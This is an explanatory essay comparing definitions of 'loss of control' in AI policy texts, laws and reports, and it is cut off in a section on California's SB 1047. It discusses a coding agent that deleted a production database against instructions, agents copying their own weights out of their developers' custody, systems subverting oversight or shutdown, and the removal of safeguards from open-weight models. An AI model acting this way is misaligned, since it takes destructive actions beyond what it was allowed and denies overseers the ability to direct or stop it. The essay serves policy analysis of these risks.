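# What "loss of control" means in AI policy texts

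## Who loses control, and of what, when a policy text says "loss of control"?

In AI policy, "loss of control" refers to a family of risks in which people can no longer direct AI, or something that AI has changed. The term appears in laws, AI companies' safety policies and chapters of expert reports, but not always with the same meaning. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date" and thinks it covers a "very wide spectrum". The risks range from a chatbot getting round one of its own safety rules to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, which some experts take seriously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and 29 governments back.

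The risks called "loss of control" differ in their remedies as well as their severity. One minister may use the phrase for a model resisting shutdown, and another for thieves copying a model. The first risk calls for better training and monitoring, and the second for physical security.

### Control, alignment and oversight

An AI model is a computer program that developers mostly train on data instead of writing by hand. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which are stored in files. Anyone who has these files can run the model and alter it. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. An AI system is one or more models together with the parts around them, such as an interface, content filters and the tools the model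 may use. A developer can therefore control at least two things, the running system and the files, and can lose control of either one while keeping control of the other.

Controlling a running system involves directing it, seeing what it does, and being able to correct or stop it. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) handle refunds. The manager sets the rules, reads the log of payments, and can reverse a payment or switch the agent off. Without the log, the manager would not know when to switch it off. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired. They add that other writers use the word differently. Some use it far more broadly, such as Chin, Chiodo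 and colleagues (2026), who define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

Casper and Mindermann use "alignment" for creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. A misaligned system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was misaligned, but nobody had lost control of it, since the researchers could watch it fail and could stop or retrain it. Conversely, a system that nobody can stop may go on doing what people want for as long as its objectives agree with theirs. Misalignment and loss of control are therefore separate conditions,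 although misalignment makes a loss of control more likely, and more harmful if it happens.

Oversight is the part of control that people carry out themselves. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines it as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene when required. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as one safety layer within a larger scheme of risk management, because human oversight cannot address every risk. Other layers, such as a spending limit, restricted permissions or an automatic cut-off, work without anyone watching. A law can require a human reviewer, and an agency can appoint one, without giving anyone the power to change a decision. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely a formality unless reviewers have good enough information, enough time to study it, the right to intervene and a way to change what happens next. An official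 who must approve four hundred automated benefit decisions in a morning has the authority but probably lacks the time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight".

### Five questions

Most of the confusion about the phrase clears up if a reader puts five questions to any sentence about lost control.

1. **Who loses it?** *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places the loss with developers who can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* the system has to be outside *anyone's* control. If a developer cannot stop its system but the company that owns the computers can still cut the power, only the first definition applies.
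2. **Over what?** It may be a running system, a set of files, the spread of a dangerous skill, or a country's institutions.
3. **Through what cause?** Misalignment is one cause. Theft, deliberate publication, a plain malfunction and ordinary convenience are others.
4. **To whom, if anyone, does it pass?** A thief who copies a model gains what the developer lost. When a system is merely erratic, no one gains anything.
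5. **Can it be regained?** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Looser definitions also admit a failure that ends when an engineer restarts the machine.

The answers tend to fall into four groups, and these are the four senses of the phrase.

| Sense | Who loses it | Over what | Usual causes | Who gains it | Can it be regained? |
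|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a system's behaviour | Those who built or run the system; at the extreme, everyone | A running AI system | Misalignment, malfunction | The system, or nobody | Anything from a quick restart to never |
| Loss of custody of a model | The developer | Copies of the model weights | Theft, leaks, publication | Whoever holds a copy | Rarely, since nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
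| Loss of control over proliferation | States | Who obtains dangerous capabilities | Rival developers, open-weight releases, theft | Other states, companies, criminals | Hardly, though defences can limit the harm |
| Loss of human influence over society | People in general | Economy, culture and government | Handing over decisions, often under competitive pressure | AI systems, the few who run them, or nobody | At first yes; later it gets harder |

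A car skidding on ice is an everyday example of lost control over behaviour. The driver is still turning the wheel, but the car no longer responds. A bolting horse is closer to what worries AI researchers, because the horse is trying to get somewhere.

Losing custody is like sending a private photograph to one friend, who forwards it. The sender still has the picture, unchanged, but no longer knows who else has it or what they are doing to it. "Loss of control" was used for both this and the skidding car's kind of loss before AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at how other industries use the phrase and found that nuclear regulators apply it both to a runaway chain reaction and to a licensed radioactive source that has gone missing. Unlike a missing source, copies of a model can be in thousands of places.

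States lose control over proliferation when they can no longer limit who has a capability. This can happen even if every developer guards its own weights perfectly, because a rival can build an equally capable model. Similarly, if somebody posts a video showing how to open a common bicycle lock with a ballpoint pen, the police can no longer limit who knows the trick, even though the manufacturer has lost no property and the pen does just what the thief wants.

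In the last and slowest sense, people lose control by gradually handing it over. Suppose a residents' association lets a managing agent handle its accounts, then its contracts, then the agenda of its meetings. The agent is honest and competent, but after ten years no resident can read the accounts or knows how to replace the agent. This resembles what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions until they have lost control themselves. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only the *active* form, in which the system works against oversight.

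A single episode can involve more than one sense of "loss of control". If an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside server, it has escaped direction, and its developer has lost custody of a copy. If a criminal group then finds and uses that copy, the episode also involves proliferation. It helps to ask the five questions again at each step, because the person who could have prevented the first loss may have no power over the third.

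### The prime minister's statement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, the House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers. The Prime Minister's Office published his main points the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants G20 members to agree on four "guardrails" for AI, under the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

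That principle answers two of the five questions, the first only loosely. In it, "humans" might lose control of AI systems, but "humans" could mean a company's engineers, governments or everyone alive. The cause appears elsewhere in the statement, where Burnham warns of systems that could build themselves "without human control", a process known as recursive self-improvement. Companies would start this process themselves, without any machine rebelling, by taking people out of the work of developing the next model. Burnham does not say who would gain control or whether anyone could get it back, though the phrase "a dangerous tipping point" suggests he doubts that anyone could.

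The first guardrail is about control over a system's behaviour. Its wording closely matches the parts of control, which are direction (AI "does what we want"), seeing (people "can tell when it is going wrong"), and correcting or stopping (they can "step in").

The fourth guardrail, by contrast, calls for AI that is a force for good and is "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Here the danger can come from a system that obeys its user perfectly. The same statement mentions a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham thought its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If he is right, the attackers may have had those tools under control throughout. This is the language of proliferation, with some of the language of custody. According to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said in the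 committee room that part of the duty falls on developers, who should work out how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". A developer does that by guarding its weights and choosing its customers, but a state that wants to keep the same capabilities from criminals also has to worry about every other developer.

A third idea appears in Burnham's remark that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Here, voters and the governments they elect would lose control. He does not say who would gain it, but the companies that build AI are the obvious candidates. This is close to loss of human influence over society, but not the same. Burnham is talking about who steers the technology, whereas loss of human influence involves AI taking over decisions across the economy, culture and government. A government could regulate every AI company in the country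 and still let AI make the government's decisions.

The two remaining guardrails are for developers to be open about risks and to let independent experts check how they manage them. Both are forms of oversight that would help somewhat against all four losses, rather than descriptions of a separate loss.

### The words and the event

The published statement does not contain the words "loss of control". Byrne used them in the committee, when he told Burnham that companies using AI to improve AI, with no humans in the loop, created "a new risk of loss of control". In the same question, he asked about defences against AI-enabled attacks. Burnham replied that there had to be "control at every level". He also read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control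 them". A search of the exchange for "loss of control" would find Byrne's question but neither of these answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the worry about losing control of AI back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote in the early decades of computing. "Loss of control" is a recent policy term, however, and most of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed did not mention it.

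Texts that use the phrase "loss of control" should be distinguished from texts that describe the same event in other words. When legislators put the phrase into a law, a regulator will eventually have to decide which events it covers, whatever each legislator had in mind. A description in other words is good evidence of what its writer feared, but it is no evidence that the writer accepted the term or anyone's definition of it. Counting only uses of the phrase would make Wiener seem uninterested in the subject, while counting every description as a use would wrongly list Burnham as a supporter of a term that his office's statement does not contain.

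## What do texts mean when they say an AI system has escaped its developers' control?

Most English-language definitions of "loss of control" describe an AI system that acts against the direction of the people who built or run it, and that those people cannot reliably correct or stop. Stix and colleagues compared definitions from laws, expert reports and research papers, and found that they had little else in common. Some definitions cover a coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a few files. Others are so strict that Stix and colleagues thought no system on the market in late 2025 was likely to meet them.

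### The wording, clause by clause

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice gives makers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) a way to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. It covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. The word "reliably" makes the definition broader still. If an assistant follows 99 out of 100 instructions and its owner can switch it off whenever she likes, she may still have lost control on a literal reading, because she cannot count on it to follow every instruction and the definition sets no acceptable failure rate.

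The bar is lower still in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy would evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The bill defines them through a list of alternatives, which Stix and colleagues quote in full. An AI system may:

- behave contrary to its instructions or programming
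- deviate from rules that its designers or operators set
- alter its operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operate beyond its intended scope
- pursue goals other than the intended ones
- subvert oversight or shutdown
- behave unpredictably in some other way "so as to be harmful to humanity"

Any one of these is enough to count as a loss of control. Only the last item mentions harm, and the natural reading is that the harm condition applies only to that item. If so, an airline's chatbot that writes a poem for a passenger counts as a loss of control, because it has operated beyond its intended scope. If the harm condition applied to the whole list, most everyday glitches would not count. The bill is also the only one of these texts that specifies "designers or operators" as the people who lose control.

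The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control", not just their developers', and people have "no clear path to regaining control". The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a meeting of scientists in Singapore, uses nearly the same sentence. It says "human control" instead of "anyone's control" and gives AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) as an example of such a system.

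The match between the two texts is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, also sat on the planning committee in Singapore. Sören Mindermann helped coordinate the writing in Singapore, and the contributor list gives the Safety Report as one of his affiliations. In the July 2026 version, Casper and Mindermann dropped the mention of AGI, so readers no longer have to picture a machine that may be years away. They also stated that the definition covers both active loss of control, in which systems undermine control, and passive loss of control, in which people cede it.

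Like the Safety Report, a statement that experts signed in 2025 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai first describes systems "outside of anyone's control". The Safety Report then discusses the chances of regaining control, while the Shanghai statement adds "posing catastrophic and existential risks". A 2025 report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND also ties the term to consequences, defining it as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

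*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes two views of how loss of control relates to harm. In the more common view, loss of control is a hazard, a dangerous state that may or may not end in harm, like failed brakes on an empty road. A few writers consider it a harm in itself, because losing control over an AI hurts people psychologically whatever happens next. Either way, a definition that required actual damage would exclude near misses, which are often the least harmful warnings. RAND's "potentially" and the Shanghai signatories' "risks" allow for near misses, but only those on a very large scale.

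| Text | What triggers the term | How capable the system must be | Is harm required? | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No level given | Not in the definition, but the Code covers only risks with a significant market impact | Yes, even quickly |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Systems operate outside anyone's control | General-purpose, and well beyond the systems of the time | No | No clear path |
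| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The same | General-purpose, and substantially beyond the systems of early 2026 | No | Only at extreme cost, or never |
| Tegmark and colleagues, Singapore 2025 | Systems operate outside human control | "Advanced", with AGI as the example | No | No clear path |
| Casper and Mindermann, Singapore 2026 | The same | "Advanced" | No | No clear path |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | General-purpose | A catastrophic or existential risk | No condition |
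| RAND, 2025 | Human oversight fails to constrain an AI | Autonomous and general-purpose | Unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences | No condition |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Any item on the list | Any AI system | Only in the last item, on the natural reading | No condition, so a brief lapse counts |

Writers differ on how capable an AI system must be for loss of control to apply. Stix and colleagues found that some reserve the term for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

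### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible"

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the Safety Report's definition. It replaced the condition that there be no clear path to regaining control with the condition that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition now depends on how hard it would be to regain control rather than on whether people know a way to do it.

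The 2025 and 2026 definitions can disagree about whether a case counts as loss of control. Suppose a system has spread through every data centre in a country, and everyone knows that cutting the power to all of them for a week would stop it. The path to regaining control is clear, but taking it would be ruinous. Read literally, the 2025 definition excludes this case and the 2026 definition includes it. Now suppose a company's engineers spend two days trying to work out why an agent ignores its off switch, then find a mistyped line in a settings file. They had no clear path for those two days, but regaining control cost them almost nothing. The 2025 definition arguably covers this case, and the 2026 definition does not.

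So the new wording is broader in some ways and narrower in others. It can be hard to apply during an emergency, because people may not know what regaining control will cost until they have done it. The definition also gives no figure for "extremely".

Three months earlier, Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 wording left it open whether a case counts if regaining control is very difficult and expensive but still possible. Such cases do count under the new wording. Charlotte Stix was in the writing group for the 2026 edition, so her team's criticism may well have prompted the change.

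*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on the new definition's distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. In the first case, governments need to contain the system by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks or power. They then need to remove it before switching everything back on, since otherwise it would resume what it was doing. In the second case, no response plan helps, so the work has to be done beforehand. For example, engineers could fit energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, so that regaining control would be extremely costly rather than impossible.

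Gruetzemacher also takes the 2026 definition to cover only catastrophic and existential risks, which is narrower than its wording. Control can be hard to regain even when losing it does little harm. For example, a self-copying program that spreads to ordinary computers around the world and wastes a little electricity might be impossible to eradicate. It would fit the definition, but hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. Still, his reading has some support, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the scenarios in its chapter as "particularly severe" and distinguishes them from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, which it treats as reliability problems.

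### The deleted database

One such case shows how much the definitions differ. In 2025 a coding agent wiped an entire production database (the live records a business runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues use the incident to compare the Code of Practice with the 2025 Safety Report.

The case seems to count as loss of control under the Code. The agent did the opposite of what it was clearly told, so the person instructing it could not reliably direct it. Losing one of the three abilities is enough, even if the person could still shut the agent down. The case does not count under the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple. The 2026 wording gives the same result.

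The other texts also differ on whether this case counts as loss of control. The agent meets at least the first item on the Hawley-Blumenthal list, behaving contrary to its instructions. It does not meet the Singapore definition, for the same reason that it does not meet the Safety Report's, and it falls well short of the catastrophic risks in the Shanghai statement. RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight failed to constrain the agent, and the consequences were certainly unintended, but they were hardly "potentially catastrophic" unless catastrophe for a single business counts.

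If the business had kept no backup, the records would have been lost for good. The result under the Safety Report's definition would still be the same, because that definition depends on whether people can regain control of the system. An agent that copies itself to servers nobody can find may meet the definition before it has done any damage. Permanent damage and permanent loss of control are easy to confuse because people call both "irreversible".

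### What Apollo Research found in 130 works

Stix and colleagues could not tell from comparing definitions which events researchers have in mind, so they examined the scenarios that researchers describe. This analysis is the main part of their *Loss of Control Playbook*, published on 24 November 2025, according to Apollo Research's *Technical AI Governance* page. They started with 130 works, including academic papers, think-tank reports and government publications, and applied three filters.

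1. Does the work contain a scenario? A passage had to explain how an outcome would come about, through either a detailed story or a detailed argument.
2. Is it a loss-of-control scenario? It had to fit at least one of four definitions, namely those in the Code of Practice, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios did.
3. Is the outcome concrete enough to put a price on? Twelve were.

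Four of these twelve end in human extinction. Two others involve engineered pandemics, and two involve disruption of critical infrastructure, such as blackouts. The remaining four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic collapse and a case of mass manipulation.

The team then plotted the twelve on a graph of severity against persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm while it unfolds, not counting the work of repairing damage already done. They measured both by economic cost, reasoning that a disaster generally costs more if it hurts more people or lasts longer. About half of the estimates came from existing studies of the same or similar disasters, and the rest were the team's own rough calculations. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion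 based on a value of $50,000 per life.

Since the costs vary so much, the scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Stix and colleagues used a scale on which an event that costs one dollar scores 0 and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. They drew two boundaries on it to separate three degrees of loss of control.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. It lies below about $1.4 billion, a score of 62.
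- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in the four extinction scenarios.

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies of which incidents matter at the national level. The agencies set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion, which the team adjusted for inflation. Because all twelve scenarios lie above the adjusted threshold, the team inferred that "loss of control" does not cover events below it. A deviation, such as the deleted database, is therefore not a loss of control.

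### Problems with the method

The biggest problem with the graph is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for persistence as for severity. According to a footnote, they did this because the scenarios seldom contain enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and all twelve lie on the diagonal.

The method therefore cannot identify events that are severe but brief, or mild but lasting. A trading agent that destroyed $50 billion in one afternoon before the exchange halted it would have a persistence score of 73. The self-copying program that nobody can eradicate would score 45 if it cost the world $5 million, and would count as a deviation, which is by definition easy to contain. The 2026 Safety Report's definition gives the opposite result in both cases. The team's subjects for future research do include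 scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge.

One of the twelve scenarios already looks like this. In it, an email-writing tool gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful, and years pass before everyone notices the pattern. The team assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people. At $2,305 each in yearly medical costs, that comes to $6.32 billion, enough to meet the threshold for bounded loss of control. The harm is hard to notice, but once people have noticed it, the company could presumably change or withdraw the tool. If the rise were only a fifth of a point, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would fall below the threshold, which supposedly no concrete scenario does.

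The figures are also not quite consistent. According to another footnote, the cheapest scenario on the graph costs $30 billion, which would score 71, well above the line. But the appendix lists the email tool at $6.32 billion and a hacking scenario at $3 billion. The hacking scenario scores 64, barely above the line.

The 2011 assessment contained several thresholds, and Stix and colleagues used the highest as their boundary. The threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. Using that figure instead would not change how any of the twelve scenarios is classified, but it could matter a good deal for real incidents. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, it would be odd to call that only a deviation when a cyberattack that did the same damage would count as a national event.

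A more basic problem is that most of the 130 works never use the phrase "loss of control." The twelve scenarios therefore show which disasters writers on AI risk describe in detail, but not what anyone means by the term. Nobody writes a detailed scenario about a deleted file, but that doesn't mean a deleted file couldn't count as loss of control. The sample is also small and lopsided, since six of the twelve scenarios come from two works.

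The three degrees are still useful. A minister who hears that an AI system is "out of control" would benefit from knowing both how bad the damage is and how hard it is to stop, and "deviation" is a useful word for minor cases. Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are not exact. The $1.4 billion line is convenient, but the review does not establish that the meaning of the phrase changes there.

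Stix and colleagues think the drafters of the Code of Practice probably did not mean to count the deleted database as a loss of control. Their first reason is that the literature contains no concrete scenario so small, but this argument has all the weaknesses of the review. Their second reason is much better because it comes from the Code itself, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Such risks have a "significant impact on the Union market" and can spread "at scale across the value chain". One business losing one database does neither. A defect that made thousands of copies of the same agent ignore their instructions might do both, so the incident could still be evidence of a risk that the Code covers. The distinction matters in practice because legislators now use the phrase. California's SB 53, for example, includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must report.

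### Misalignment, malfunction and human intent

Many texts treat loss of control as a result of misalignment. The Code of Practice lists misalignment as one possible source of the risk, along with self-replication, deception, power-seeking and several others. The Safety Report puts loss of control under the heading "Risks from malfunctions". To reconcile the two, Stix and colleagues treat misalignment as one kind of malfunction and add another, "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended without pursuing any objective of its own.

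One example of a pure malfunction involves GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. When users asked about a certain odd string of letters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. The string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it, and the model had no aim in giving the wrong answer.

Both kinds can fall under the term because most of the definitions describe what people can no longer do, whatever the reason. For example, a bank's payment agent might keep sending money after its operators have told it to stop. Training may have taught it to put completing payments ahead of following instructions, or a software fault may have left it repeating the same step. Either way, the operators cannot direct it.

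Control can also fail without any malfunction. Barrett and colleagues, who borrow their method from safety engineering, stress that a group of AI systems could become dangerous even if each one works exactly as its developers trained it. Gruetzemacher describes many agents that compete for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before people can step in. He calls such cases accidental and recommends automatic circuit-breakers for them, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against a system that deliberately undermines control, he recommends measures that escalate step by step, because an intelligent opponent will adapt. A circuit-breaker that suits a runaway loop may be useless against a system that has learned what triggers it.

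People may want an AI system to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or an emotional attachment to an AI system. Casper and Mindermann add that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents. They cite the projects Conway and Moltbook as signs that agents can already act with considerable independence, even earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. A system that evades oversight because its owner told it to has not malfunctioned, so the Safety Report's malfunction heading fits this part of the chapter poorly. Stix and colleagues allow that misuse might cause malfunctions, but their claim that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction also looks too strong.

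Chin and colleagues object more generally that writers, including Stix and her co-authors, define loss of control without first defining control. They say staying in control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and parts whose goals are sufficiently aligned. Misalignment is a failure of only the fourth. The objection is fair for most of the texts, but perhaps slightly unfair for the Code of Practice, whose phrase "direct, modify, or shut down" comes close to defining control.

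A text that equates loss of control with misalignment leaves out breakdowns, bad interactions between sound systems, and sabotage. Its readers may then think the problem is solved once developers can give a model the right objectives. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would still occur, and they build the last part of the *Playbook* on this point. They expect competition to push companies and governments to give AI systems more and more access and authority, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". In that state, a system has enough capability, resources and permissions that a single malfunction could cause a loss of control. Because nobody can prove that no malfunction will ever happen, they conclude that every deployment is "a roll of the dice" and that people should assume a malfunction will eventually happen.

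The strength of this argument depends on how the risk changes from one deployment to the next. If every deployment carries the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* deployments is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a chance of one in a thousand and a thousand deployments, that is 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as deployments increase. But if the risk started at one in a thousand and halved with each deployment, the total would never exceed 0.2 per cent. To keep the total low, safety would have to improve faster than use expands. Stix and colleagues doubt that it will, partly because every change to a system or its surroundings brings new risks. They do not estimate the probabilities, however, so they show that a loss of control could become likely but not that it will.

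Stix and colleagues' practical advice does not depend on that argument. Researchers disagree about which capabilities lead to loss of control, and at what level, so Stix and colleagues recommend working on three things outside the model: its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use the system), its affordances (the tools and connections it can use) and its permissions (what it may do with them). For a coding agent, this could mean working on a test copy instead of the live system, connecting to the production database only when the task requires it, and being allowed to read records but not delete them. An agent with read-only access cannot wipe a database, whether it is misaligned, broken or following a saboteur's orders.

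## When does the phrase mean that a developer has lost track of its model?

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." This can be true even if the model has always followed instructions. The developer can still direct, retrain or switch off its own copy, but it no longer has custody of the copies on other people's computers.

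Writers on AI often use ordinary verbs when a developer loses track of its model and reserve "loss of control" for systems that escape direction. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models and loss of control under separate headings, although they warn that the risks of open weights spread "irreversibly once weights are released". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people can use and modify open-weight models "without oversight and control by the initial developer". If a sentence describes a developer losing control of a model's weights or copies, it is probably about custody of the model.

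### Five ways to lose custody

| Route | What the developer loses | Who gains control | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Control of the stolen copy | The thief | Only by catching the thief before he copies it |
| Accidental leak | Control of every downloaded copy | Everyone who downloaded one | Only if nobody has downloaded it yet |
| Open release | The same, by choice | Anyone who wants a copy | No |
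| Alteration by others after release | Any say in how the altered copy behaves | Whoever alters it, then whoever downloads the result | No |
| A model that copies itself out | Custody of the copy and direction of the system | Perhaps nobody | Only by finding every copy |

A thief wants a model that obeys him. Once he has the weights, he can run it without the developer's filters, and it may well obey him better than it obeyed paying customers. The police can seize his hard disk, but they can hardly prove that it held the only stolen copy. An accidental leak has much the same result. If an employee puts the weights in a public folder and notices before anyone has downloaded them, she can undo the leak by deleting the folder. If she notices a day later, there may be hundreds of other copies that she can't delete.

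A developer that releases a model openly does the same thing on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares two releases. The first, of a model that was later found to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, could be reversed. OpenAI could not reverse the second, of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. A company that hosts a model can also fix it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

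Other people then change the copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team did something similar with about a hundred examples. Llama 2 is now an old model, but the practice has continued. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned (trained further) specifically to disable safeguards.

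Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model is weak evidence that models derived from it are safe. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and publishes it. Someone removes the refusals, someone else merges the result with another model, and a third person connects it to tools and uploads it under a new name. No one has tested what the third person uploaded, and the developer may not know that it exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this "loss of visibility", because the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source.

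A model can be altered without leaving its developer's custody, though. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's own computers, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a model's protections that way. The company still knows where the altered copy is, and it can detect such a customer and cut off access.

### Outside whose control?

The Safety Report's definition requires systems to operate "outside of anyone's control". A stolen model is outside its developer's control, but the thief controls it, so it doesn't meet the definition, however much damage the thief does with it. The same goes for leaked and published models, because whoever has a copy can direct and delete it.

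When a million people have copies of a model, nobody controls the model as a whole, because nobody can delete every copy. This matters a great deal for policy, but it does not meet the definition, which is about AI systems that operate, and someone controls each running copy. Counting it as loss of control would take "anyone" to mean one person with power over every copy. On that reading, any popular program that people can download and keep, such as a calculator app, would be outside anyone's control.

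A thief can also lose control of the model, and he may know less about it than the engineers who trained it. If the model stops responding to him and spreads, the incident may meet the definition because of what happened after the theft, not because of the theft itself.

Other definitions give different results. The Code of Practice refers to "humans" losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Thieves are human, so theft alone probably does not count. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, is less clear because it includes systems that operate beyond the scope "intended by human designers or operators". A stolen model that writes malware for a gang does what its new operators intend but presumably goes far beyond what its designers intended, so whether it counts depends on how a court reads the word "or".

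The first two senses overlap only when a model copies itself. For example, an AI agent might, against its instructions, copy its own weights to a rented server and keep running there. The company has then lost control of the copy, but no thief has gained it. The server's owner could shut the copy down only if he knew it was there, so until then he has little control over it either. If the agent keeps copying itself, regaining control might become extremely costly or impossible, as the 2026 definition requires.

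Small changes to this story separate the two senses again. If a hacker gets into the company's network and tells the agent to send him the weights, he has used the agent to steal them, and he controls the copy he receives. If the agent copies itself to another folder on the company's own network and the engineers find it the next morning, the agent has disobeyed, but no copy has left the network.

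### The ordinary meaning in other fields

Outside AI, "loss of control" is a normal way to describe losing custody of something. Nuclear regulators use it for missing radioactive sources. Stix and colleagues also found cybersecurity guidance that uses it for unauthorised access to personal data, and defence documents that use it for lost, stolen or compromised information. Some defence documents also use it when an adversary gains control of a nuclear weapon, even though the weapon is then still under someone's control. The breach of personal data is the closest match to a stolen model, because in both cases the owner keeps the original and the intruder has a copy. Stix and colleagues thought these other fields were of limited use for defining the term in AI, where the system itself may drive the loss. That is a good reason to treat disobedient agents differently, but it does not apply to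 stolen weights, which are passive. An official who has spent her career on data breaches would reasonably take "the company lost control of its model" to mean that someone had stolen it.

### Escaped weights and shutdown in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered both kinds of event in one law, mainly for models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and CalMatters' tracking page, *SB 1047* (2024), lists it as failed on 29 September 2024. The bill's wording is still useful because it distinguishes between disobedience and custody more clearly than most later texts do.

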